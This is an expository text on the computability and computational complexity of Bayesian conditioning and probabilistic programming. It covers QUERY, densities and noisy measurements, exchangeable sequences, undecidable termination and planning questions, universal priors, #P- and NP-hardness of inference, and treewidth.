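Besides positive probability, the theorem requires a program that can match each possible value to its own whole number. Positive probability is not enough because a model can give it to every fraction between 0 and 1. Every interval contains infinitely many fractions, so a program that receives better and better approximations to one of them can never determine which one it is.

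### Bayes' rule as an algorithm

To condition on the exact value of a continuous quantity, a program can use the density of the observation under each hypothesis. Ackerman and colleagues show that if this density is computable, positive and bounded, then so is the posterior computable. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a set of hypotheses is

(prior average of the density, counting only hypotheses in the set) / (prior average of the density over all hypotheses).

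The density has to be bounded because a program can examine only part of the prior in finite time. If the unexamined part has probability 0.001 and the density is never above 2, that part adds at most 0.002 to either average. The density also has to be positive so that the denominator is not zero. The program will then eventually find a positive lower bound for the denominator, which it can use to control the error of the division.

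Suppose, with invented densities, that soil moisture x has density 2x after a rainy night and 2(1 − x) after a dry one. Rain has a prior probability of 0.2, and the moisture is exactly 0.8. The two densities are 1.6 and 0.4, so the posterior probability of rain is

0.2 × 1.6 / (0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.5.

QUERY can produce the same answer if the condition program flips a weighted coin. The program divides each density by the bound, 2, to get the probability of accepting, which is 0.8 for a rainy night and 0.2 for a dry one. QUERY then needs about three tries on average. Simulating the moisture and checking it to four decimal places would take about 16,000 tries and give only an approximate answer.

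The halting construction fails only one of the theorem's requirements: its densities are positive and bounded, but not computable.

### Measurements with errors

Random measurement error can supply the density that a model lacks. Let U be the true moisture and X = U + E the reading, where the error E is independent of everything else in the model and has a bounded, computable density. If the moisture is u and the sensor shows x, the error must be x − u, so the density of the reading at x given moisture u is the density of the error at x − u. This can be computed even if the density of U cannot.

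Freer and colleagues work through the case of an error that is equally likely to be anywhere between −e and e. Its density is 1/(2e) in that range and 0 outside it. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the prior of every moisture level within e of the reading by the same factor, and rules out all other levels. The factor cancels, which leaves

P(mushroom | X = x) = P(mushroom | U is within e of x).

The left side conditions on an event of probability zero, but the right side conditions on an interval. QUERY can condition on the interval by accepting every run in which the simulated moisture is within e of the reading. If e is 0.05 and the reading is 0.02, the moisture must be between 0 and 0.07, and the probability of a mushroom is 0.035. Accepting a range of values gives the exact probability for this sensor, but it gave only an approximation for an exact sensor, for which the right answer would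 be 0.02.

If the error follows a bell curve, QUERY can accept each run with a probability that depends on how far the simulated moisture is from the reading. This probability is 0.61 at one standard deviation and 0.14 at two.

The theorem requires a computable density for the error, and a computable distribution doesn't always have one. The density is the derivative of the function that gives the probability of an error below each value. In 1971 John Myhill found a computable function whose derivative is continuous but not computable. Ackerman and colleagues note that sufficiently smooth computable distributions do have computable densities, because a computable function that is twice continuously differentiable has a computable derivative.

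### Does noise make the theorem harmless?

There is a good case that the noncomputability theorem is harmless, since all real measurements are noisy. According to Freer and colleagues, computable densities exist in most models that arise in statistical practice, especially finite-dimensional models.

Noise makes conditioning computable even in the halting construction. Suppose the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001. A machine that halts at step 10 or later produces stripes so narrow that, for readings well inside the interval from 0 to 1, they change the density of the reading by less than a billionth. A program can therefore calculate the posterior very accurately by running the first dozen or so machines for ten steps each.

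But this is the posterior given a noisy reading, and statisticians who treat a measurement as exact want the exact posterior. In the halting construction, repeating the calculation with less and less noise gives posteriors that converge to the exact one. However, Ackerman and colleagues show that, as with narrowing a range around the reading, no program can work out how little noise is enough for a desired accuracy. A program that did this could compute the noisy posterior at that noise level and so find the exact posterior to any accuracy, which is impossible.

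We also can't rely on a posterior that seems stable as we reduce the noise, because it may still change. In the simplified model with one machine and two equally likely hypotheses, suppose the machine halts at step 1,000. If we reduce the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 1,000 at a time, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻³⁰⁰, the posterior stays almost exactly at 1/2. At 10⁻³⁰³, it is close to 4/7 or 2/5.

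This is no obstacle for somebody with a real sensor, because no instrument measures moisture to 300 decimal places, and they can put the sensor's actual error into the model. The argument from noise is weaker when the observation doesn't come from an instrument. For example, someone using the table tennis model might want to suppose that two players are exactly equally strong. That supposition has no measurement error, and adding some would change the question.

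### Sequences in which order doesn't matter

Some useful models, such as the variant of Church's `mem` that sorted days into types, lack the density that Bayes' rule requires. Conditioning can still be computable in these models because of a symmetry such as exchangeability. A sequence of random values is exchangeable if reordering the values never changes their probability.

A standard example is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The probability of drawing red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and that of black, red, red is also 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. After k reds in n draws, the next ball is red with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), the same formula as for the probability of a disease in the next patient.

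The formulas agree because of a theorem Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931. It states that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no values has the same distribution as flips of a coin whose weight, θ, was drawn at random beforehand. For this urn, θ is uniform between 0 and 1, like the unknown rate of the disease. In 1937 de Finetti extended the theorem to sequences of real numbers, where what is drawn beforehand is a distribution instead of a single weight.

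*Computable de Finetti measures* (Freer and Roy, 2009) proves that any program that generates an exchangeable sequence of real numbers can be converted into one that generates the hidden quantity, and the proof gives a method for doing so. In general we don't know how fast the proportion of reds in a long series of draws converges, so the method can't simply use that proportion to estimate θ.

Instead, Freer and Roy use the moments of θ, which are the averages of θ, θ², θ³ and so on. The average of θᵏ is the probability that the first k draws are all red. A program can compute these probabilities from any sampler for the sequence. For the urn, they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The moments are enough to compute the distribution of θ, because polynomials can approximate any continuous function of θ, and the average of a polynomial in θ is a sum of multiples of moments.

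*Posterior distributions are computable from predictive distributions* (Freer and Roy, 2010) explains that this conversion also makes some conditioning possible. After we observe some draws, the remaining ones still form an exchangeable sequence. A program can generate this sequence if it has a rule for predicting the next draw from the earlier ones, and the conversion then gives the posterior distribution of θ. For example, after two reds and a black, the urn contains three red balls and two black ones. The next draw is red with probability 3/5, the next two are both red with probability 2/5, and the next three are all red with probability 2/7. These probabilities are the first three moments of the posterior.

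The result makes a strong assumption, that we can already predict the next value from earlier ones, which is itself a form of conditioning. It adds a way to get from these predictions to their hidden cause. The conversion is also useful for generating data, because the urn program has to update its counts after every draw, while a program that picks θ first can generate all the draws in parallel.

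### How programming languages handle exact data

Many languages build the requirement for a density into their observation statements. To condition on a moisture reading of 0.8, a programmer has to write something like `observe(Normal(u, 0.1), 0.8)` rather than just state the value. This says that the reading came from a bell curve centered at u, which has a known density.

These languages typically give each run a weight instead of rejecting it, and multiply that weight by the density at every observation. In the rain example, 1,000 runs would include about 200 with rain, each with a weight of 1.6, and 800 without, each with a weight of 0.4. Both groups have a total weight of about 320, so the probability of rain is again 0.5. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Conditional Probability and Bayesian Updating in Programming* (Di Gianantonio and Edalat, 2025) proves that when the densities are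 suitably bounded and continuous, the answer from rejection approaches the weighted answer as the range of accepted values narrows around the observed one.

Weights can be wrong because a density depends on the units of measurement. Changing the units usually multiplies every run's weight by the same factor, which cancels. Jules Jacobs showed in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) that this fails if different runs observe different quantities.

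Suppose a program flips a fair coin and observes a mushroom's height on heads and its mass on tails. The probability density is 10 per metre at the observed height and 0.1 per gram at the observed mass. The posterior probability of heads is then 10/10.1, or 99%. If the programmer switches from metres to centimetres, the density at the same height becomes 0.1 per centimetre, and the posterior probability falls to 50%.

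Jacobs has the programmer specify the width of an interval around each observed value. The probability that the height falls within a one-millimetre interval is about 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, and the probability that the mass falls within a one-gram interval is about 0.1. The posterior probability of heads is then 1/11, whatever units are used. The intervals can even be infinitely narrow if the program keeps track of their relative widths.

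Another approach is to derive the density from the program's text. *Exact Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Disintegration* (Shan and Ramsey, 2017) presents a method in which the programmer writes the observed quantity as an expression, such as x + y. The method then uses algebra to turn the original program into one for the posterior. For example, suppose x and y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and x + y is observed to be 1.5. Then y = 1.5 − x, which is between 0 and 1 only if x is at least 0.5, so the posterior for x is uniform between 0.5 and 1.

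The observed quantity must be stated explicitly, as with QUERY, which also avoids the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. But the noncomputability theorem implies that no method of this kind can work on every program.

### Changing what counts as an event

Di Gianantonio and Edalat make conditioning computable by restricting the events on which a program can condition. They define an event as a pair of sets, O and O′, that don't overlap. If the outcome is in O, a program can confirm that the event happened, and if the outcome is in O′, a program can confirm that the event didn't happen. Both sets must be open, which for real numbers means that every point in the set has a small interval around it that is also in the set. A good enough approximation to an outcome in either set therefore shows which set it is in. For the event "the moisture is below 0.3", O contains the levels below 0.3 and O′ the levels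 above it, while 0.3 itself is in neither.

To condition on such an event, a program repeats the simulation until the outcome is in O. If the outcome is in O′, the program tries again, and if it is in neither set, the program runs forever. The probability of n failures followed by an outcome in both A and O is P(O′)ⁿ × P(A and O). Adding this up over all n gives

P(A | (O, O′)) = P(A and O) / (1 − P(O′)).

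If the outcomes that lie in neither set have total probability zero, this equals the ordinary conditional probability. The new formula is useful when a program has only partial information about the event. Suppose it has established so far that moisture levels below 0.29 belong to O and levels above 0.31 to O′. If moisture is uniform, the formula gives a probability of 0.1/0.31, or about 0.323, that it is below 0.1. The correct value is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.333. As the program learns more about the event, its estimate can only rise, so it approaches the correct value from below. The usual ratio would give 0.1/0.29, or about 0.345, which is too high. Further information can move that ratio in either direction.

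However, the framework does not allow direct conditioning on exact values. No interval fits inside a single point, so for the event "the moisture is exactly 0.3172...", O is empty. The program searches forever, and the framework assigns every possible result a probability of zero. The framework is consistent with the noncomputability theorem because the theorem concerns the observations that the framework excludes. Programmers can still use exact data by weighting runs, but this requires a computable density.

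## Undecidable questions about programs, plans and universal priors

QUERY can condition on any observation that has positive probability, but somebody has to know that the probability is positive. No program can determine this in general, even for models that contain only whole numbers.

### Is the condition possible?

Let M be any Turing machine. A prior program flips a fair coin until it lands heads and outputs the number of flips, T, so that T = t with probability 1/2ᵗ. The condition program runs M for T steps, accepts if M has halted by then, and rejects otherwise, so it gives an answer on every run.

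If M halts at step k, the condition program accepts whenever T is at least k, which has probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. If M never halts, the condition program never accepts. The condition therefore has positive probability exactly when M halts, so a program that could always determine whether a condition has positive probability would solve the halting problem.

The probability of the condition is still computable. To find it to within one in a million, we run M for 20 steps. If M halts by then, we know the probability exactly, and if it doesn't, the probability is below one in a million. But no program can always distinguish a tiny probability from zero.

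This is consistent with the theorem that discrete conditioning is computable, because Ackerman and colleagues assume that the observation has positive probability. Freer and colleagues likewise leave the output of QUERY undefined when the condition can never accept. If M halts at step 5, QUERY needs 16 tries on average, but if M never halts, there is no posterior to sample. Even a million rejections would not show whether the condition is impossible or just rare.

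A programmer could make the condition also accept any run with probability one in a million, whatever M does. QUERY would then always stop, but its output could be badly wrong. If M halts at step 100, almost every accepted run would come from this extra rule, so QUERY would in effect sample from the prior.

### Will the program stop?

QUERY also requires its input programs to halt with probability one. Kaminski and Katoen (2015) proved in *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination* that checking this is harder than the ordinary halting problem.

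Logicians measure this kind of difficulty by counting quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every". "M halts" means that there is a number k such that M has stopped by step k. This statement has one quantifier, and a program can check whether M has stopped by any given step. "Program Q halts on every input" has two quantifiers, because it means that for every input there is a k such that Q has stopped by step k. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one, because a single number can encode several numbers. The number of alternating quantifiers needed to state a question gives its level in the arithmetical hierarchy, and every level contains questions that don't appear at any lower level.

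Kaminski and Katoen found the exact level of several questions about probabilistic programs:

| Question | Written with quantifiers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Is the average output above q? | There is a number of steps by which the outputs so far contribute more than q. | 1 |
| Is the average output below q? | There is a gap such that, for every number of steps, the outputs so far contribute less than q minus the gap. | 2 |
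| Does the program stop with probability one? | For every margin, there is a number of steps by which the probability of having stopped is within that margin of 1. | 2 |
| Is its average running time finite? | There is a bound such that, for every n, the first n terms of the average add up to less than the bound. | 2 |
| Is its average running time finite on every input? | For every input, there is a bound such that, for every n, the same holds. | 3 |

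The proof that stopping with probability one needs two quantifiers starts with any ordinary program Q. It constructs a new program that runs Q on a random input, choosing input 0 with probability 1/2, input 1 with probability 1/4, and so on. If Q fails to halt on input 9 alone, the new program runs forever with probability 1/1,024. The new program stops with probability one only if Q halts on every input, so this one question includes a halting question for each of infinitely many inputs.

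With ordinary halting, we can confirm a "yes" by waiting for the program to stop. Here, waiting may never confirm either answer, because the runs that haven't stopped yet might or might not stop later. Even an oracle for the halting problem would not be enough to decide the question. With one, we could check any particular margin, so we would eventually detect a program that fails, but we could never finish checking all the margins for a program that succeeds.

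The average output of a program can be noncomputable even if the program stops with probability one. The probability of each separate output is computable, but a very improbable output can be large enough to affect the average. In Kaminski and Katoen's example, a program picks numbers i and k with probabilities 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ and 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. It outputs 2ᵏ⁺¹ if another program Q halts on input i after exactly k steps, and 0 otherwise. The size of the output cancels the improbability of k, so each input on which Q halts adds 1/2ⁱ⁺¹ to the average, however long Q takes. The average is 1 if Q halts on every input and less than 1 if it doesn't. We can compute better and better lower bounds on such averages, but no general method gives upper bounds that converge to them. We can compute such upper bounds if the program stops with probability one and its outputs stay within a known range, such as 0 to 1.

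A program can also stop with probability one and still have an infinite average running time. A standard example is a walker who moves one step left or right with equal probability until reaching home. If QUERY's prior program simulates this walk and its condition accepts everything, QUERY needs only one try, but that try takes infinitely long on average. A finite expected number of tries, given by the formula 1/c, therefore doesn't guarantee a finite average running time.

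Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, studied programs in which an opponent makes some of the choices and coin flips decide the others. Suppose the opponent can repeat a step any number of times, and each repetition ends the program with probability 1/2 and otherwise quadruples the remaining work. An opponent who repeats the step n times and then stops makes the average work about 4ⁿ/2ⁿ = 2ⁿ, while one who never stops repeating it ends the program after two repetitions on average. The average time is finite against every strategy, but no single bound covers all strategies. They prove that deciding whether a program's average time is finite against every strategy is harder than every question in the arithmetical hierarchy. Deciding whether a single bound covers all strategies is back at level 2 of the hierarchy.

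These theorems concern methods that must work for every program. People and software can still prove that many particular loops stop, and can put bounds on their results.

### Plans without a deadline

Freer and colleagues' POLICY program chooses a series of actions by simulating their consequences. It assumes that every course of action ends within a fixed number of steps. Without such a limit, planning can be undecidable, as Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999).

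In a simple version of the planning problem, the world has finitely many states and the planner has finitely many actions, each of which changes the state with known probabilities. The planner can't see the state. No program can determine, for every such problem, whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal with probability above, say, 0.9.

The proof adapts an earlier result about probabilistic finite automata. These are machines with finitely many states that change state at random as they read each symbol of a string. No program can determine, for every such automaton, whether it accepts some string with probability above a given threshold. The proof applies this result to planning by treating each symbol as an action and each string as a plan.

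With three actions and a limit of ten steps, a program could check all 59,049 plans. Without a limit, it can try longer and longer plans and will eventually find a good one if there is one. But if it hasn't found one yet, it can't determine whether to continue.

This difficulty arises even in a world with finitely many states, because the planner can't see the current state. It has to decide from probabilities alone, such as a 30% chance that a treatment has worked, and each action can produce probabilities that have never come up before. If the planner could see the state, it would need only one decision for each state.

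The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, extends the result to a broad class of problems with no fixed time limit and only probabilistic information about the state. Some of these problems discount future rewards. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, and no reward is larger than 1, everything after the first 200 steps adds less than a hundred-millionth to the total. A finite, though enormous, calculation can therefore find the best achievable total almost exactly, but it is still undecidable whether that total is above an exact threshold.

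### A prior over all programs

So far we have assumed that the model is given. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for a reasoner who knows nothing in advance except that some program produces the data. We feed random coin flips to a universal machine as if they were a program. The prior probability of a string of symbols is the probability that the machine's output begins with that string.

A program of L bits is drawn with probability 1/2ᴸ, so shorter programs get more weight. Suppose the data are 0101010101, and that (with invented lengths) a 20-bit program prints 01 forever while a 35-bit program prints these ten symbols and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but the shorter program is 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as probable.

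This prior can learn any computable sequence. Suppose a 100-bit program produces the data. The prior then gives every initial stretch of the data a probability of at least 1/2¹⁰⁰. That probability is the product of the probabilities the prior gave to each successive symbol. If the prior gave the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less more than 100 times, the product would fall below 1/2¹⁰⁰. So this happens at most 100 times, and after the last time the prior always gives the correct symbol a probability above 1/2.

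The prior is noncomputable, but we can approach it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 1/2ᴸ each time an L-bit program produces the string in question. We never learn how much is still missing, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may yet print the string. Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios of two such sums. A newly discovered program can move a ratio up or down, so our estimates of a prediction are not even guaranteed to be lower bounds.

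Freer and colleagues say that QUERY, which takes a computable prior program as input, does not use a universal prior. Solomonoff's prior is noncomputable even before any data arrive, whereas in the examples of noncomputable conditioning on exact values, the prior was computable and the noncomputability arose from conditioning on the observation.

### Putnam's argument

No computable prior can learn every computable sequence, by an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor that always gives a probability for the next symbol, we can write a program that runs the predictor on the symbols so far and prints whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability. (If the program can only approximate the probabilities, it can print a symbol whose probability is certainly below 0.6.) The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

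The argument also gives another proof that Solomonoff's prior is noncomputable. If it were computable, Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence on which the prior makes infinitely many bad predictions, but Solomonoff's prior makes only finitely many on any computable sequence.

We could add the troublesome sequence to the predictor's list of possibilities, but the improved predictor would have a troublesome sequence of its own. The program for that sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor and an instruction to output the opposite of each prediction. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that very powerful computable predictors exist but must be complex, and that Gödel's incompleteness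 theorem prevents mathematicians from discovering them by analysis.

Putnam's construction needs a predictor that always answers, since otherwise the program that does the opposite of each prediction could wait forever. Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys* (2025), describes a predictor that need not always answer. After n symbols, it runs roughly the first log₂ n Turing machines until one of them reproduces all the data and predicts another symbol. Every wrong prediction eliminates a machine, so the predictor makes at most about 20 mistakes in a million symbols. On any computable sequence, its failure rate approaches zero.

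However, this predictor may give no answer until it has seen enough data. If machine number 100 produces the sequence, answers are guaranteed only after the first 2¹⁰⁰ symbols. No machine, even one that sometimes fails to answer, can learn every computable sequence in the stricter sense of eventually making no more mistakes.

### What a mechanical Bayesian can learn

Putnam's argument applies to all computable learners, Bayesian or not. In *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism* (1988), Osherson, Stob and Weinstein found a handicap that affects only Bayesians. In their setting, a learner sees random draws from an unknown set and must eventually settle on a correct description of it. A Bayesian learner must always name a description with the highest posterior probability.

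They constructed a problem that a computable learner can solve and that a noncomputable Bayesian can also solve. Computable learners can behave as Bayesians on this problem, but none that do can solve it. Daniel Roy later found that the posterior in this construction, given the whole infinite sequence of draws, is discontinuous everywhere. Ackerman and colleagues therefore consider it less relevant to statistics than their own examples, in which the posterior is continuous.

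Belot reaches a more favourable conclusion about predicting sequences of 0s and 1s. If a computable learner can learn to predict every sequence in a collection, some computable Bayesian can too. But the most powerful of these Bayesians may never become confident in their predictions, however much data they see, and they can't always use a prior that includes everything they know. This is a real loss, because we use probabilities partly to judge when to trust a prediction.

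A learner may also have to find a distribution from random data it produced. According to *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit* (2017), no computable learner can eventually settle on a correct answer for every computable distribution. But if one program can compute all the distributions on a list, a computable learner can succeed for every distribution on that list. QUERY's users are in a similar position to this second learner, because they specify the possibilities in advance.

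Even with a computable prior, the posterior may not approach the truth as data accumulate. In 1949 Joseph Doob proved that, under mild conditions, it does for a set of true values with prior probability one, but the theorem doesn't specify which values these are. *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) gives an answer in terms of computability.

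They use Claus-Peter Schnorr's definition of randomness. A value is not random in this sense if a program can describe a series of regions that all contain it and whose prior probabilities are computable and shrink towards zero. With a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the number 1/3 is not random, because narrower and narrower intervals around it form such a series. The random values have total prior probability one.

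Huttegger and colleagues prove that the posterior approaches the true value with probability one if that value is Schnorr random and the data eventually reveal it in a suitably computable way. The unknown weight of a coin meets the second condition, because the proportion of heads reveals it. In more complicated models, the posterior can fail to approach a true value that isn't random. For example, when the data are whole numbers and the unknown is the entire list of their probabilities, a Bayesian program with a computable prior can fail to learn the true list, even though another program could compute that list exactly.

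### Probabilities for statements of arithmetic

Putnam also wanted a theory of inductive reasoning to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities that a learning machine could use. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examined whether a theory can have both when its language includes arithmetic.

A well-known proposal by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir gives every true statement of arithmetic probability 1. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define which statements of arithmetic are true. A formula for Gaifman and Snir's probabilities would define the true statements as those with probability 1. These probabilities therefore lie beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

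Mercier and colleagues then require probability 1 only for statements that follow from the standard axioms of arithmetic. A program with an oracle for the halting problem can now compute a suitable prior. The program goes through all the statements in order and accepts each one that is consistent with the axioms and the statements already accepted. If a statement is inconsistent with them, the program accepts its negation. This produces a complete and consistent set of beliefs, and averaging several such sets gives a prior with probabilities between 0 and 1.

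An ordinary program can produce guesses that converge to these probabilities, but it never shows how close they are. No prior of this kind is computable. If one were, a program could go through the statements and accept each one or its negation, always keeping the probability of everything accepted so far above zero. The program would then produce a complete, consistent extension of the axioms, which no program can do, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

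This result rests on a very demanding requirement, that the reasoner be certain of every theorem before anyone has proved it. Mercier and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, such as only that a reasoner who has learned A and that A implies B should conclude B. QUERY doesn't need probabilities for all statements of arithmetic. Its prior program can treat "M halts" as a coin flip, much as a person might guess, and its condition program can run M for a thousand steps and reject any guess that the run contradicts.

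## Inference that is computable but takes too long

If a model has finitely many possible outcomes, a program can list them all, keep the ones that fit the observation and add up their probabilities. This always gives the exact posterior and shows whether the observation is possible. But each added yes-or-no variable doubles the list, so listing every outcome soon takes too long. Much faster methods exist for many models, but there is probably no fast method for all of them, because it could also quickly count the solutions of any logical formula.

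### Counting solutions with one extra coin

Let x, y and z each be 0 or 1, and let F be a formula with three requirements: at least one of x and y is 1, z is 1 if x is 1, and y and z are not both 1. A prior program flips a fair coin to set each of x, y, z and a fourth variable, a. The condition program accepts if a = 1 and F is true, or if a = 0 and x, y and z are all 0.

| x, y, z | F | If a = 1 | If a = 0 |
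|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | false | reject | accept |
| 0, 0, 1 | false | reject | reject |
| 0, 1, 0 | true | accept | reject |
| 0, 1, 1 | false | reject | reject |
| 1, 0, 0 | false | reject | reject |
| 1, 0, 1 | true | accept | reject |
| 1, 1, 0 | false | reject | reject |
| 1, 1, 1 | false | reject | reject |

Three of the 16 equally likely outcomes pass, and two of those three have a = 1, so the posterior probability of a = 1 is 2/3.

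The same construction works for any formula. If F has s solutions, the condition program accepts s outcomes with a = 1 and one outcome with a = 0, so

P(a = 1 | accepted) = s / (s + 1).

If this probability is p, then s = p / (1 − p). An algorithm that computes the posterior exactly can therefore be used to count the solutions of any formula, so exact inference is #P-hard. The one accepted outcome with a = 0 ensures that the posterior is defined even if F has no solutions.

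Written as a Bayesian network, the model grows only in proportion to the length of the formula F. Each requirement becomes a variable whose parents are the few variables it involves, and a chain of further variables checks whether all the requirements hold.

### Rough answers can be just as hard

Distinguishing s solutions from s + 1 requires detecting a difference of 1 / ((s + 1)(s + 2)) in the posterior. With 300 variables, this can mean computing the posterior to 180 decimal places, far more than anyone needs for a practical question such as the probability of rain.

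Approximating the posterior is also hard. If F has no solutions, the posterior is 0, and if it has any, the posterior is at least 1/2. Suppose we add two requirements to the example, that y is 1 if x is 1 and that at least one of x and z is 1. Each rules out one of the two solutions, and the posterior drops from 2/3 to 0. A program whose error was always below 1/4 could determine whether any given formula has a solution, which is an NP-hard problem.

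We can widen the gap by biasing the extra coin. If a = 1 has a prior probability of 0.99, the posterior is either 0 or at least 0.99, and we can tell which even with an error of 0.49. A method that ignores the model and always answers 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed error bound below 1/2. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved this in 1993. In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012), Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha credit the NP-hardness of inference to Gregory Cooper (1990) and that of approximation to Dan Roth (1996). For randomized methods that may occasionally fail, the result requires the slightly stronger assumption that such methods can't solve NP problems in polynomial time either.

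Estimating a probability to within a fixed error is hard only because of the observation. Without an observation, 10,000 runs of the prior program usually give the probability of any event to within 0.01, no matter how many variables the program has.

### Is the probability above 60%?

A doctor may only want to know whether the probability of a disease is high enough to justify treatment. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) describes how to turn such a threshold question into one about whether a machine accepts more than half the time, which puts the threshold question in the complexity class PP.

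The machine that tested whether rain was more likely than not given the wet lawn needs only one change for a threshold of 0.6. If it rained, the machine now accepts with probability 1 / (2 × 0.6), or about 0.83, instead of always. It still flips a fair coin if the lawn is dry. Over 1,000 typical mornings it accepts

0.83 × 200 + 0.5 × 720 ≈ 527

times. This is more than half because the posterior, 0.71, is above 0.6.

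The threshold question is also PP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any question in PP. Fast answers to it would let us count a formula's solutions exactly. For a formula with 300 variables, we could ask whether it has more than 2²⁹⁹ solutions, then halve the remaining range with each further question. After about 300 questions, we would know the number.

Exact inference therefore takes polynomial time only if P = PP, and approximate inference only if P = NP. If P = NP, approximate inference does take polynomial time. Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that a program that solves NP problems quickly can also estimate counts to within a small percentage, and a posterior probability is a ratio of two such counts. Exact counting seems to be much harder. Computational Complexity cites Seinosuke Toda's theorem that the whole polynomial hierarchy reduces to #P. Questions in this hierarchy can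 have any fixed number of alternating quantifiers over strings of limited length, while NP allows only a single "there is". So exact inference might still take more than polynomial time even if P = NP, which few experts expect.

### Recovering a key

All these results concern the worst case, and perhaps only contrived formulas are hard. Cryptography provides models in which a typical observation is hard.

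Suppose a program picks a random 128-bit key, uses it to encrypt a known message and outputs the encrypted text. Running the program takes a fraction of a second. Conditioning on its output means finding the key. Turing's colleagues faced this task with Enigma, and modern ciphers are designed to make it infeasible. QUERY would need about 2¹²⁸ tries, which would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion tries a second.

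In cryptography, a function f is one-way if a program can compute f(x) quickly, but no fast program, given f(x) for a random string x, has more than a negligible chance of finding a string that f maps to the same value. Conditioning x on the value of f(x) gives a uniform posterior over the strings that f maps to that value, so a single sample from the posterior would be one of them. So if one-way functions exist, some models can be run quickly, but no fast program can sample their posteriors, even for most of the observations the models produce.

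Their existence is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a program could find the key one bit at a time by checking whether any key that starts with given bits produces the text. Each check is an NP problem, and 128 checks would be enough. But P ≠ NP may not guarantee their existence, because NP problems could be hard in rare cases and easy in typical ones.

Everyday observations reveal much more about their causes than ciphertext reveals about its key. Cipher designers try to ensure that a 128-bit key with 127 correct bits produces text no closer to the original than a random key does. Someone who is partly right about the weather can usually tell, because rain leaves separate traces on the lawn, the pavement and the neighbour's car. Cryptography shows that inference can be hard in typical cases, but it gives little reason to think that common-sense inference is typically hard.

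### Planning is harder still

POLICY, the program that chooses actions by simulating their consequences, must choose an action after each possible observation. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, a ten-step strategy specifies an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations. There are 2¹⁰²³ such strategies, a number with 308 digits.

A program can explore one sequence of actions and observations at a time, keeping only the best value so far at each step and reusing the memory. The class PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that a machine can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of PP. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning a limited number of steps in a partly hidden world is PSPACE-complete. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem decidable, but it is still at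 least as hard as exact inference.

### Why chains and trees are easy

Inference is easy in many large models because each variable interacts with only a few others. Suppose that it rains with probability 0.6 after a rainy night and 0.1 after a dry one. Overall, it still rains on 20% of nights, and the sprinkler still runs on 10%.

A wet lawn on the first morning gives rain a probability of 0.714. The probability of rain on the second night is then

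0.714 × 0.6 + 0.286 × 0.1 ≈ 0.457.

If the lawn is wet again the next morning, Bayes' rule raises this to

0.457 / (0.457 + 0.543 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

Each additional night takes the same few operations, so after 60 mornings the program has done 60 rounds of arithmetic, although there are 2⁶⁰ possible histories of rain. It doesn't have to list these histories because earlier nights affect tomorrow's weather only through tonight's.

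The same idea works if the variables form a tree. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that inference on a tree takes time proportional to its size.

### Treewidth

Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. For a Bayesian network, the relevant graph has an undirected edge between every two variables that appear in the same table.

Suppose four gardens, A, B, C and D, lie in a ring around a pond, and flooding in each garden is related to flooding in the two next to it. To remove B from the calculation, we take each combination of values for A and C and add up the two possibilities for B. The resulting table links A and C directly, like an edge between them. That edge divides the ring into two triangles, ABC and ACD, and no step involves more than three gardens.

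Chandrasekaran and colleagues define treewidth using triangulated graphs. A graph is triangulated if every cycle of more than three vertices has an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. The treewidth of a triangulated graph is one less than the size of its largest group of mutually linked vertices. The treewidth of any other graph is the lowest treewidth among the triangulated graphs that can be made by adding edges to it. The ring of gardens has treewidth 2, and a tree has treewidth 1.

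The junction-tree method, a standard inference algorithm, uses tables that each cover at most one more variable than the treewidth. For 1,000 yes-or-no variables and treewidth 5, it needs at most 1,000 tables of 64 rows. But the treewidth of a square grid equals its side length, so the largest tables have about two billion rows for a 30-by-30 grid and 2¹⁰¹ rows for a 100-by-100 grid, which is tiny for a photograph.

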